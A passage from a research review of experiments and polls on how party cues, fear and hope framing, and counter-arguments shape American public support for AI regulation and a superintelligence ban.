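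|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +23 | +16 | +1 | 0 |
| Democratic | +16 | +18 | 0 | 0 |
| Republican | +12 | +20 | −11 | +11 |

Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the experts' position on China's currency, whichever label they saw. On cap and trade, only the Republican label had an effect, and it pushed the two groups in opposite directions. Given how many of each took part, average support would have fallen by only about 1 point, so a researcher looking only at the average would have concluded that the label did almost nothing.

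The Democrats' reaction is odd, because 58% of Democrats in the control group supported cap and trade. They may have reacted out of party loyalty, rejecting whatever Republicans endorse. But they could also have been making an inference about the policy, if they suspected that a scheme Republican economists like must be lenient on polluters.

Guisinger and Saunders attribute the contrast to what people already thought. Few people in either party agreed with the experts about China's currency, so there were many people to persuade and the issue did not divide the parties. On cap and trade, the parties were already 40 points apart. On the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement procedure, where about 70% of the control group had no opinion, experts with no stated party persuaded members of both parties. Party labels were therefore least necessary on the issues people had heard least about,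 which may seem to contradict the idea that party cues matter most on new issues.

The two findings are compatible if a party cue works by giving people new information. Readers would have expected Democratic experts to favour cap and trade, and that label didn't change anyone's view. Support from Republican experts was a surprise. The same pattern appeared with a possible airstrike on Iran, which the experts opposed. Republicans became 14 points less likely to back the strike when they read that Republican experts were against it, and the other labels made no clear difference. On a new issue, a party's position is new information to everyone, but so are the arguments and nearly everything else about the issue.

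The next table shows how much a party label adds to an expert's opinion, compared with experts who had no stated party. The figures are simple averages of the published estimates for all nine issues, in percentage points of agreement.

| Label | Democratic readers | Republican readers |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's experts | −1 | +3 |
| The other party's experts | −8 | −4 |

Each average has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points. The clearest effect is that the Republican label put Democrats off, while neither party's support rose much when its members heard from their own experts. Guisinger and Saunders mention a similar result from an earlier experiment by the political scientist Adam Berinsky on a hypothetical war in Korea. Republican support for the war repelled Democrats, but Democratic support didn't attract them. If this holds for AI, recruiting a party's leaders would lose a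 campaign more support in the other party than it gained in their own. These experiments did not test lists of signatories from both sides, like that of the *Statement on Superintelligence*.

Nine issues are too few to establish why the effects of cues vary. Guisinger and Saunders could randomise the labels but not how polarised each issue was, and the issues differed in many other ways. Military intervention in Syria doesn't fit their explanation well. Few people agreed with the experts and the parties were close together, yet the messages had little effect, which Guisinger and Saunders attribute to weariness after the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They also had no group that read the passage without a source, so the large shifts in opinion on China's currency combine the effects of the information in the passage and the prestige of "experts".

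### A direct test on AI regulation

One experiment did vary both the source and the content of messages about AI and then measure support for regulating it. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, first analysed American media coverage of AI and what political and other elites told the public about it. They then randomised the content and source of media messages in a preregistered experiment within a representative US survey. The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, automation of jobs, and the social effects of large language models. Besides asking for opinions, they used "quasi-behavioral" measures, which generally means asking people to do something small, such as sign a petition.

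Only the abstract is publicly available. It contains no estimates and doesn't name the sources, so readers can't check the results or tell whether the sources included party leaders. Mitts (2025) still listed the study as a working paper on a CV dated July 2025. According to a profile of Raviv by the Columbia Data Science Institute, she found that information from trusted, nonpartisan sources can significantly shift views about AI. That may refer to this experiment, but the profile doesn't include figures or name the study. None of the three themes was a pause or a ban on superintelligence.

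### How AI regulation becomes partisan

Voters can follow their party on AI only if the parties take different positions, and at first they mostly didn't. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129. About two-thirds thought it better to start regulating AI than to wait, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans saw its social and ethical risks as a major concern. The parties disagreed about how to regulate it, with 67% of Democrats choosing formal government regulation but only 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred lighter oversight. With a 2% response rate and only about 43 Democrats, the survey could easily have missed moderate differences, so the disagreement over methods is better established than the agreement over risks.

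Jacobson and colleagues describe four potential triggers of a partisan split: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who takes part in the debate, and which existing policy area the bill falls under. They traced these triggers through four cases of state AI regulation.

In 2019, Idaho legislators debated a bill to regulate software that assesses the risk of releasing defendants before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could be racially biased, which opponents disputed. The bill's Republican sponsor then stressed transparency instead and dropped a requirement that the tools be free from bias. The legislature passed the bill unanimously. Colorado's 2021 debate on insurers' use of AI centred on racial discrimination. Industry groups opposed civil rights and consumer groups, and the vote split along party lines. A year later, some Colorado Republicans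 voted for strict limits on facial recognition, including a pause on new purchases by police and schools. Six academics had testified or written in favour.

These cases suggest that an argument can trigger party loyalties without a leader's name attached. In Idaho, the sponsor stayed the same but changed his argument. However, the bills differed in too many ways to show how much any one trigger mattered. The bail industry, which the software threatened, helped draft the Idaho bill, and its lobbying may have mattered more than the new argument. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that passed, so they missed any that partisanship blocked.

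By their reasoning, the novelty of the problem should help a superintelligence ban win support from both parties, since neither party owns the issue of losing control over a machine. The ban's strictness should hurt its chances, since a prohibition is about as far from light oversight as a policy can get. No state legislature in their study debated such a ban.

### Trump and the states

National leaders have since taken clearer positions, especially on whether the federal government should preempt state AI laws by overriding or blocking them. A provision in Trump's tax and spending bill would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues. Every Democratic senator and all but one Republican opposed such a ban, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of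 bipartisan populist fury*. In December 2025, Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the order made the political alignments on AI clearer.

Republican voters still heard conflicting cues. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed preemption, and the administration was fighting Republicans in Utah over an AI safety bill. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), Dean Ball, the lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, said that most Republican voters were unconvinced that having no rules would be best.

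Eichen and colleagues expected a partisan divide over strict government regulation of AI, but found majorities in favour in both parties. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports a survey from April, four months after Trump's order. Republicans were more opposed to AI regulation than other voters, but more of them wanted it than opposed it, even when told that it might make America lose its lead over China.

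These polls don't rule out that Trump's opposition had an effect. Republican support for regulation might have been higher if he had said nothing, and many voters may never have heard of his order. A voter could also support both regulation and preemption, wanting strict rules but preferring that Washington write them.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* comes closer to a test of sources. The institute, which opposes preemption, asked voters about statements on AI by Pope Leo XIV, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Voters agreed more with the pope and the senator than with the investor. But each man's statement was different, so voters may have been responding to what was said rather than who said it.

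### The gaps between voters

The size of the party gap depends on what a poll asks about AI. In November 2025, the Pew Research Center reported that Republicans and Democrats had become about equally concerned about AI in daily life, but Republicans had more trust in the United States to regulate it effectively. People tend to trust the government more when their own party runs it, so this gap in trust may have more to do with Trump being president than with views on AI.

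The parties are also fairly close in their beliefs about catastrophic risk. Eichen and colleagues found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. The gap is wider on economic questions. In a survey in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans opposed new data centres in their area (*AI Topline*, 2026). It also found that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing work to AI.

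Opinions of AI companies have changed most. According to The Washington Times (2026), the Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations found that Democrats and Republicans saw these companies roughly the same way in 2024. By May 2026, Republicans viewed them more favourably than before and Democrats had almost no favourable view of them. But people who like AI companies may still want rules for them.

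### Leaders moving voters, or voters sorting themselves

The gap between the parties on a policy can grow even if nobody changes their mind about it, so a growing gap alone doesn't show that leaders have persuaded voters. Suppose there are 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and 60 in each party favour an AI law. A year later, 70 Democrats and 50 Republicans favour it. Ten Democrats may have come to support the law and ten Republicans to oppose it, each following their leaders. But the poll results would be the same if ten Republicans who favour the law had become Democrats and ten Democrats who oppose it had become Republicans. To tell which happened, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly and see whether their opinion or their party changed first.

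*AIPolitics 18*, by Kyle Saunders (not the co-author of the foreign policy experiments), applies this distinction to AI. He argues that in the decades after 1970, American voters with consistent views moved to the party that matched those views once its leaders had made their positions clear. On this account, leaders show voters where each party stands without changing what voters believe.

Voters can also apply values they already hold to a new subject. A Republican who dislikes government rules in general may oppose AI rules before any politician has mentioned them, and a Democrat who distrusts large companies may also distrust OpenAI. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that views on how to respond to AI already align with people's broader political preferences. This alignment fits that explanation, but it would also appear if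 people had taken their views from their party.

Some party gaps reflect who belongs to each party. *The Politics of AI*, which uses Gallup data on American workers, found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for education. This finding concerns use of AI rather than opinions of it, but the parties' worries about jobs might differ for similar reasons.

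Media coverage makes it even harder to separate the influence of leaders from the influence of arguments. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles, found that articles in liberal-leaning outlets expressed more aversion to AI than those in conservative-leaning outlets, and more concern that it would magnify social biases. Democrats who follow liberal-leaning outlets and Republicans who follow conservative-leaning ones therefore hear different arguments as well as different leaders.

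The change in opinion about AI companies is the best sign that national politics has moved voters. Few Americans switch parties within two years, so switching probably can't explain such a large change. But Democrats may have been reacting to what the companies did, including their closeness to the Trump administration, rather than to anything Democratic leaders said.

Searches found no experiment from 2026 that randomly attributed an AI policy to Trump or to congressional Democrats. Such an experiment could settle part of this question. Preemption would be a good topic because Trump supports it and other prominent Republicans oppose it, so every version could be truthful. Some Republicans would read about the proposal with no source named, others would read that Trump supports it, and others that DeSantis opposes it. Each version would appear both with and without a reason. For a superintelligence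 ban, one version could name Steve Bannon and another Bernie Sanders, provided the wording covered only what both have endorsed.

The experimenter would have to analyse each party separately, because opposite reactions could cancel out, as they did on cap and trade. With support near 50%, the experimenter would need about 325 Republicans per version for an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point shift among them. Detecting a 5-point shift would take nearly 1,600.

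## Which arguments change opinion

Many messages about AI name no expert or politician, so they can persuade only through their arguments. Which arguments work better depends a good deal on what the experimenter measured. An argument that makes people more afraid of AI may add little support for a law, and one that increases support for a regulator may not increase support for a pause in AI development.

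### News articles on benefits and risks

In an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025, researchers tested the effects of framing, which means stressing some considerations about an issue over others. In May 2024, about 3,000 American adults read about AI and then answered questions on its future. A control group of 1,330 read only a one-sentence definition of AI. Another 829 read the definition and a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, such as more accurate diagnoses and teaching tailored to each pupil. A third group of 877 read an article of similar length on the same subjects that emphasized what could go wrong, for example that students might stop learning to write and spend more time with devices than with teachers.

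The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from that of the control group, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do AI's benefits outweigh its risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No significant effect | +0.21 |
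| Should scientists understand all future problems before releasing more AI? | No significant effect | +0.31 |

The risks article lowered support for developing AI by about 11% of the length of the scale, and the benefits article raised it by 4%. The researchers report identical figures, including p-values, for the second and third questions. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the result for development may be unreliable.

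Beliefs about AI's effects moved almost four times as far as opinions on regulation (0.80 against 0.21). Part of the reason may be that most people already want AI regulated, which leaves little room for support to rise. People can also become more pessimistic about AI in schools without wanting the federal government to step in. Still, policy views do respond to content. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, support for regulation was lower after the positive text on AI and the environment than after the negative one, and the positive text also raised support for government subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology.

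The last question in the table asks whether the release of AI applications should wait until scientists understand them. This has the same form as a conditional ban, but nobody in the experiment read or answered anything about prohibiting superintelligence.

The researchers excluded anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article to read, so that group may no longer have been comparable to the others. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable because the rule applied to both. Their readers differed by 0.91 points in their views on developing AI.

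Each article also contained several arguments, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which arguments persuaded people. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested much shorter messages. One sentence suggested that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and another that it brought many dangers and could end humanity. Support for developing AI was 59% after the hopeful sentence, 55% after the frightening one and 58% with neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference to support.

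The 2024 paper suggests that its articles had larger effects because they were more detailed. That is plausible, but ChatGPT's release between the two studies also changed what people knew about AI. A long article may also persuade some readers just by looking thorough, which is a cue in the elaboration likelihood model.

### Fear, hope and whether regulation would work

Unlike the two articles in the 2024 experiment, those in a study by Johanna Roniger dwelt on human extinction. She describes the study in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk), a summary of her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into a control group and three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI might cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping human control. The fear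 version covered only the dangers, the hope version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

The fear article raised people's estimates of existential risk from AI the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9% rated this risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group.

Support for regulation followed a different order. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. All three articles raised support above the control group's level. The hope article raised it most, but its lead over the other two was not statistically significant. With about 300 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the articles. If answers on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of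 1.5, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about a third of a point, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

Roniger attributes the hope article's performance largely to readers' belief that regulation would work. Its readers had more faith in regulation and also found the article more credible. Someone who expects a catastrophe but thinks laws are useless has little reason to support regulation. People who felt more afraid were also more likely to support regulation, so the fear article may have gained support by frightening people but lost some because it seemed less believable and offered no remedy.

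This explanation comes from a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into steps. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hope article raises belief in regulation's effectiveness by 0.5 points, and that each extra point of this belief is associated with 0.4 points more support. The analyst multiplies the two figures and attributes 0.2 points of support to the belief. Randomly assigning people to read the article supports the first figure, but the second is only a correlation. People who already like regulation will tend to say that it works, and if that accounts for half of the 0.4, the belief explains only 0.1 points.

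A factorial experiment could test the mechanism directly. Each reader would see a passage about the dangers, a passage on how safety rules had worked in another industry, both, or neither. If Roniger is right, the passage about rules should raise support for regulation even when the description of the danger stays the same.

The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause. People who felt afraid were more likely to support the pause, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to. This makes sense, because news of progress on safety gives readers less reason to want researchers to stop. The hopeful article could therefore help a campaign for a regulator more than a campaign for a pause.

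Roniger did not ask about a conditional ban on superintelligence, so it is hard to say which of these results applies to one. Like a pause, the ban would halt development, so fear might increase support for it. But people also have to believe that governments could enforce it and that scientists could one day confirm that the technology was safe.

Roniger urges caution about her results, because she tested many things without firm hypotheses and had one summer for the project. In her replies to readers, she accepts that the articles, which she wrote herself, differed in more than emotion. Because there was only one article for each appeal, an especially good paragraph could have produced a difference that looks like an effect of hope or fear. She also mentions that Republicans saw higher risks from AI than other people but were less supportive of regulating it, so raising the perceived risk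 won't necessarily increase their support.

### The case against extinction arguments

Some campaigners who take the risk of extinction seriously think it is a poor subject for persuading the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) recommend talking about jobs, children, relationships and mental health instead. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. Most people already favour regulation, so they are more concerned with whether people care enough to press politicians for it. In the foundation's survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, the use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

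Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of extinction fail. People avoid reminders of death and become defensive when reminded. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI rapidly improves itself feels unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things they can connect to their own lives, so a parent can more easily imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot than an unprecedented machine takeover. In the same survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships.

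They also point to internet searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 pause letter and other prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The timing fits their argument, but it is a single episode, and people may search for regulation out of curiosity rather than support for it.

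Trippenbach and colleagues raise a weak point in the psychological case in a footnote. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved public opinion even though its subject was mass death. They reply that nuclear war was not abstract to many viewers, who remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That answers the objection about personal experience but not the one about mortality, because the film must have reminded viewers of death as well. Roniger's results also count against the idea that people simply reject such messages. Her fear article was less credible than the others, yet it raised both perceived risk and support for a pause. But a survey can't show whether the article led anyone to act, and Trippenbach and colleagues are concerned with mobilisation.

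Other critics object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to the University of Zurich. They read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential risks, and the headlines about catastrophe did not distract them from the immediate harms.

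*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents this as proof that the charge of distraction is false. The result supports campaigners who want to use both kinds of argument, but it also supports part of Trippenbach and colleagues' case, since everyday harms worried people more. Worry is not the same as support for a policy, and the two kinds of argument may differ in how much they affect that support.

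Someone who fears that a chatbot will harm her child has a reason to want age limits, parental controls or liability for the company, but no obvious reason to want a ban on superintelligence, which would leave today's chatbots on the market. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that concern about everyday harms will make AI a more important political issue, and that politicians will then adopt measures that also reduce the larger risks. That could happen, but politicians could just as well satisfy these voters with a law on chatbots and children. The argument about extinction is harder to make, but it supports the ban directly.

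### What the Seismic Foundation's test measured

To support their recommendation, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

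Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons had modest appeal, and those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worse, with existential risk last overall. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it was the lowest theme "across all demographics" is too strong.

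This design measures which messages people prefer, not whether any of them persuades. The study had no control group, and nobody stated an opinion on a policy before or after reading. Suppose three messages would raise support for an AI law by 9, 6 and 3 points. If people prefer the more persuasive messages, they will pick the first as best and the third as worst. They would make the same choices if the messages changed support by 1, −2 and −5 points, even though the second and third would then reduce support.

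A simple way to score a message is to subtract the times people picked it as worst from the times they picked it as best. Each of the roughly 16,000 questions produced one best and one worst, so the scores of the 18 messages add up to zero, and some will be negative however convincing all the messages are.

People may also choose the message they already agree with. A man who worries about losing his job will probably find a message about jobs compelling, but he already holds the opinion it argues for. An unfamiliar argument could do more to change opinions and still be chosen less often than a familiar one. For the same reason, the test can't establish which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, although that was its stated purpose. In the foundation's own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to their jobs with politics,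 and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Because each theme had only three messages, one unpopular sentence can also pull down a theme's score. The mental health score was low mostly because people disliked a line in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme's average was about zero.

Trippenbach and colleagues also compared ways of presenting a theme. For jobs and children, a direct statement of the risk appealed to readers more than storytelling or a claim that many others agree. The claim of agreement is relevant to source cues because "most people want this" is a statement about who holds a view. The result suggests that readers prefer hearing about a concrete danger to hearing about agreement, though again it shows preference, not persuasion.

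Storytelling may not always do as poorly as it did in the Seismic Foundation's test, where the story was only a sentence long. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about harm from AI. Concern about AI risks rose after every story, and it rose more after stories about identifiable victims than after those that relied on statistics.

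### Explaining what AI is

In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the nonprofit FrameWorks Institute also wants to move public discussion away from existential threats, but for a different reason. It wants people to see AI as a tool that humans build and control, and that can reproduce the biases of the society around it. It therefore advises advocates to define AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data, and to say that it is not conscious.

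Its advice draws on three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. The report is new, but the FrameWorks Institute ran the experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. It tested 32 messages, each on about 225 people, and compared those people with control groups that read nothing. None of the messages named a source. The institute gives the main published results, shown below, as percentage changes from the control group on measures from 0 to 100.

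| Message | Belief measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data produce biased results (two versions) | AI is unbiased | −3.0% and −3.2% |
| Humans are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2% |
| AI "echoes" society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8% |
| AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
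| AI "amplifies" society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI "amplifies" society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% |

These effects are small, and some may be due to chance. The experiments included at least five sets of questions, so 32 messages allow about 160 comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, about eight of these would be significant at the 5% level. When looking for patterns, the institute also considered results at the 10% level, such as the 3.6% in the last row.

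All the published estimates concern beliefs about AI and bias. The institute also asked about policies, including audits of training data and a federal agency for AI. In the first experiment, it asked about halting AI development at existing companies until an independent ethical assessment had resolved all concerns, which is close to a conditional pause. Its published results don't include an estimate of whether any message changed support for this halt.

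The evidence that the FrameWorks Institute's definition of AI calms fears of a takeover is mostly qualitative. In focus groups and interviews, people who had said that AI might take over seemed reassured after reading that AI isn't conscious. The institute counts this as a success because it lets people concentrate on harms they can do something about. A campaigner for a ban on superintelligence would count it as a failure, and would add that a system doesn't have to be conscious to escape control. The definition may also be less reassuring now, because someone who has heard that AI agents broke into a company's computers may not find "a computer process for identifying patterns" an adequate description.

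Campaigners who want to avoid talking about extinction disagree about what to discuss instead. The FrameWorks Institute recommends power and injustice, while inequality was one of the weaker themes in the Seismic Foundation's test. Both findings could be right, because the institute compared its messages with no message and the foundation compared its messages with one another. A message about inequality may change some beliefs and still appeal to people less than one about their children.

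### News items on a moratorium

Few studies have measured how arguments about existential risk affect support for a pause. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such risks, ran one in April 2023, just after the open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause for at least six months. It recruited Americans through Prolific, showed each of them one real news item, and asked them before and after whether laboratories should pause as the letter demanded. The group reports 300 participants, with 50 for each item, but it lists seven items, which would require 350.

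On average, "yes" answers rose from 24% to 39%, while "maybe" fell from 37% to 34% and "no" fell from 39% to 27%. The group also asked whether the government should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly, and "yes" answers to that question rose from 22% to 35%. These changes are much larger than most others in this section, and they concern a real proposal.

The items seemed to differ greatly in their effects. After a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and a CNBC item in which Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University, argued for the pause, 54% said yes. In the Fox News survey, the share who said yes fell. The CNN and CNBC items both had headlines in favor of the pause, a particular remedy. One Fox News item instead described a danger, reporting that an AI pioneer thought it "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, and the other showed the White House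 responding to concerns about AI. The speaker, the argument, the news outlet and the choice of video or text all changed together, so any of them could explain the results.

The outlet may have mattered more than usual in this sample. A commenter on the study pointed out that 74% of the Prolific participants, before any weighting, had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Many of them probably distrust Fox News, so the same report might have been more persuasive to viewers who like the channel.

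Random variation is another possible explanation. With 50 people, a result of 54% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The 54% is also a level, not an increase, and small groups can easily start from different levels. The researchers also measured how likely people were to vote in a referendum on a pause, on a scale from 0 to 10. Russell's interview and an article in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants AI development shut down, each raised this score by 1.5 points. They might have done so for different reasons, since Russell is a respected professor with a moderate demand and Yudkowsky is a less famous writer with an extreme one.

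The average rise of 15 points is too big to be sampling error, but the news items may not have caused all of it. Participants had to give reasons for their first answer, which made them think about a proposal that many had never considered. Some who first answered "maybe" might have changed to "yes" after a few minutes even without the news item. They could also see what the study was about, because a warning about AI appeared between two identical questions. A control group would have shown how much of the change came from the survey itself.

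When readers criticised the sample size, the group replied that a small sample is enough to detect a large change. That is true of random error, but a bigger sample would not have made up for the missing control group. The group's earlier study of Americans and Dutch people, described in *Paper Summary*, also questioned everyone before and after. One reader of that study suggested that a clip of Stephen Hawking had worked so well because of his reputation as a genius, but the clip also had its own wording and arguments, which could also explain its effect.

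*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Everyone heard the same talk, so the survey can't separate the speaker's effect from that of the arguments. People who go to such a talk are also probably more open to its message than the general public.

A better version of the news study would have Russell and Marcus each record the same two arguments for a pause, and would show a control group an unrelated clip. With around 150 people per group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 24% to 39% compared with the control group. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two speakers would require about 1,500 people per speaker.

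## Counter-arguments, talking points and attacks on the messenger

Most of the experiments described so far gave people one side of the argument and then asked for their opinion. In a real campaign, opponents respond, and a message that gains 5 points in a survey may gain nothing if most people have also heard a good reply.

### Four ways to answer a message

A counter-message is a message meant to undo or prevent the effect of another. In the invented sentence from earlier, a Nobel laureate wants superintelligence prohibited for now because nobody knows how to control a machine more capable than its makers. An opponent could rebut this argument, perhaps by explaining how weaker AI systems might supervise stronger ones. She could leave it unanswered and raise a competing consideration, such as the claim that China will build superintelligence if America doesn't. Or she could discredit the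 source by pointing out that the laureate advises a company that would profit from the ban.

If she reaches the audience first, she could also warn people that they will soon hear frightening claims from scientists, and explain what is wrong with those claims. Psychologists call this inoculation. William McGuire, who developed the idea in the 1960s, thought that hearing a weakened version of an argument along with its refutation would prepare people to resist the full version, much as a vaccine does.

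The elaboration likelihood model implies that these counter-messages will work on different people. A rebuttal is an argument, so it should work best when it is strong and people think about it. It should have the least effect on people who formed their view by thinking through the arguments (the central route). People who are barely paying attention may take the mere fact that somebody disagrees as a cue.

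A competing consideration also requires thought, but it can turn people against a policy without changing their minds about the original claim. A listener may still believe that nobody can control superintelligence but oppose the ban because she would rather America built it than China. An experiment that measured only beliefs about risk would miss that effect.

Discrediting the laureate should most affect people who agreed with him because of who he was. It could also make people who think carefully read his argument with more suspicion.

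In theory, inoculation works by making people think harder about the opposing case and giving them material to think with. But more thought makes strong arguments more persuasive, so a campaigner who urges people to examine her opponents' claims could lose support if those claims are strong. Searches found no experiment that inoculated people for or against AI regulation.

The case for preventing misinformation rests partly on how poorly corrections work. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, describes experiments in which people read that volatile chemicals had caused a fire and then learned that there had been no chemicals. They accepted the correction but still cited the chemicals as the cause when they retold the story. The paper acknowledges that its advice on prevention is more speculative, because researchers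 have studied prevention much less than correction.

### Risk arguments with and without replies

An informal 2024 survey suggests that counter-arguments can reverse the effect of a message about AI risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the survey, in which about 570 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. Each person then saw one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. The survey had four rounds, with 500 people in the main one.

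In the first round, the organisers listed counter-arguments under each argument. After seeing them, 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. The organisers removed the counter-arguments in the second and fourth rounds, and estimates then rose overall. In the main round, which had no counter-arguments, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points.

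If people were equally likely to move in either direction, a split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance in about one in 80 surveys. The result is tentative because it comes from 40 people who were not randomly assigned to see the counter-arguments. The counter-arguments also came after the argument, so they were fresher in people's minds. The evidence that the arguments alone worked is weaker. In a round of 500, roughly 100 people moved up and 75 moved down, and a gap that large would occur by chance in about one in 17 surveys.

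The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, including people using AI to cause a catastrophe and change happening too fast. Arguments about AI systems as dangerous new agents came next. Arguments about AI systems as "black boxes", the size of AI's impact and the interaction of many agents did poorly.

Expert opinion came last, but this is weak evidence against campaigns built on lists of eminent signatories. The argument told people that experts gave human extinction a substantial probability, "e.g. 5%", while participants' initial estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. Someone who started at 24% might have lowered her estimate because she trusted the experts. To find out whether expert opinion persuades, AI Impacts would have needed to leave out the number or cite an expert who gives a much higher one.

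The ranking of the arguments is also unreliable. With eleven arguments and 500 people, about 45 people read each argument, and only about 16 of those would have changed their answer. If two or three people had answered differently, an argument could have moved several places.

The organisers included a control argument that they introduced as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it only described how AI could contribute to music production. It ranked third worst at raising people's estimates of the risk, but third best for how compelling they found it. People may have rated it as a good argument about music, in which case the compellingness scores don't show which arguments persuade people that AI is dangerous.

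The results also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. People who used the slider changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because they couldn't find the same spot again. Someone who accidentally moved from 24% to 22% would be counted as if the argument had lowered their estimate. People who used the buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made small answers seem normal. These effects of the answer format make a shift of 1.3 points hard to interpret.

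The survey doesn't show why the counter-arguments lowered people's estimates of risk. People may have found them convincing, or may have reacted to seeing that the claim was disputed. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to see strong counter-arguments, weak ones or none. If weak ones lowered estimates as much as strong ones, their quality would hardly matter. On policy, support for a pause was only 1 point lower in a version of YouGov's question that mentioned critics of the 2023 pause letter.

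### Rating both sides before deciding

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation shows every respondent both sides. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it surveyed 1,202 adults from online panels between 30 July and 7 August 2025. They first read a briefing on AI's benefits and dangers. For most of the proposals, they then rated arguments for and against before giving their verdict. According to the programme's summary, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), experts from each side checked that the arguments were the strongest in use. This makes it harder for researchers to favour their own side by giving it better arguments.

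One proposal would require tests of new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an approved independent body would check whether a program follows regulations and professional best practice, protects data and treats groups fairly. Programs that failed would not be approved for general use. The table summarises the ten arguments in the order people read them, with the share who found each very or somewhat convincing.

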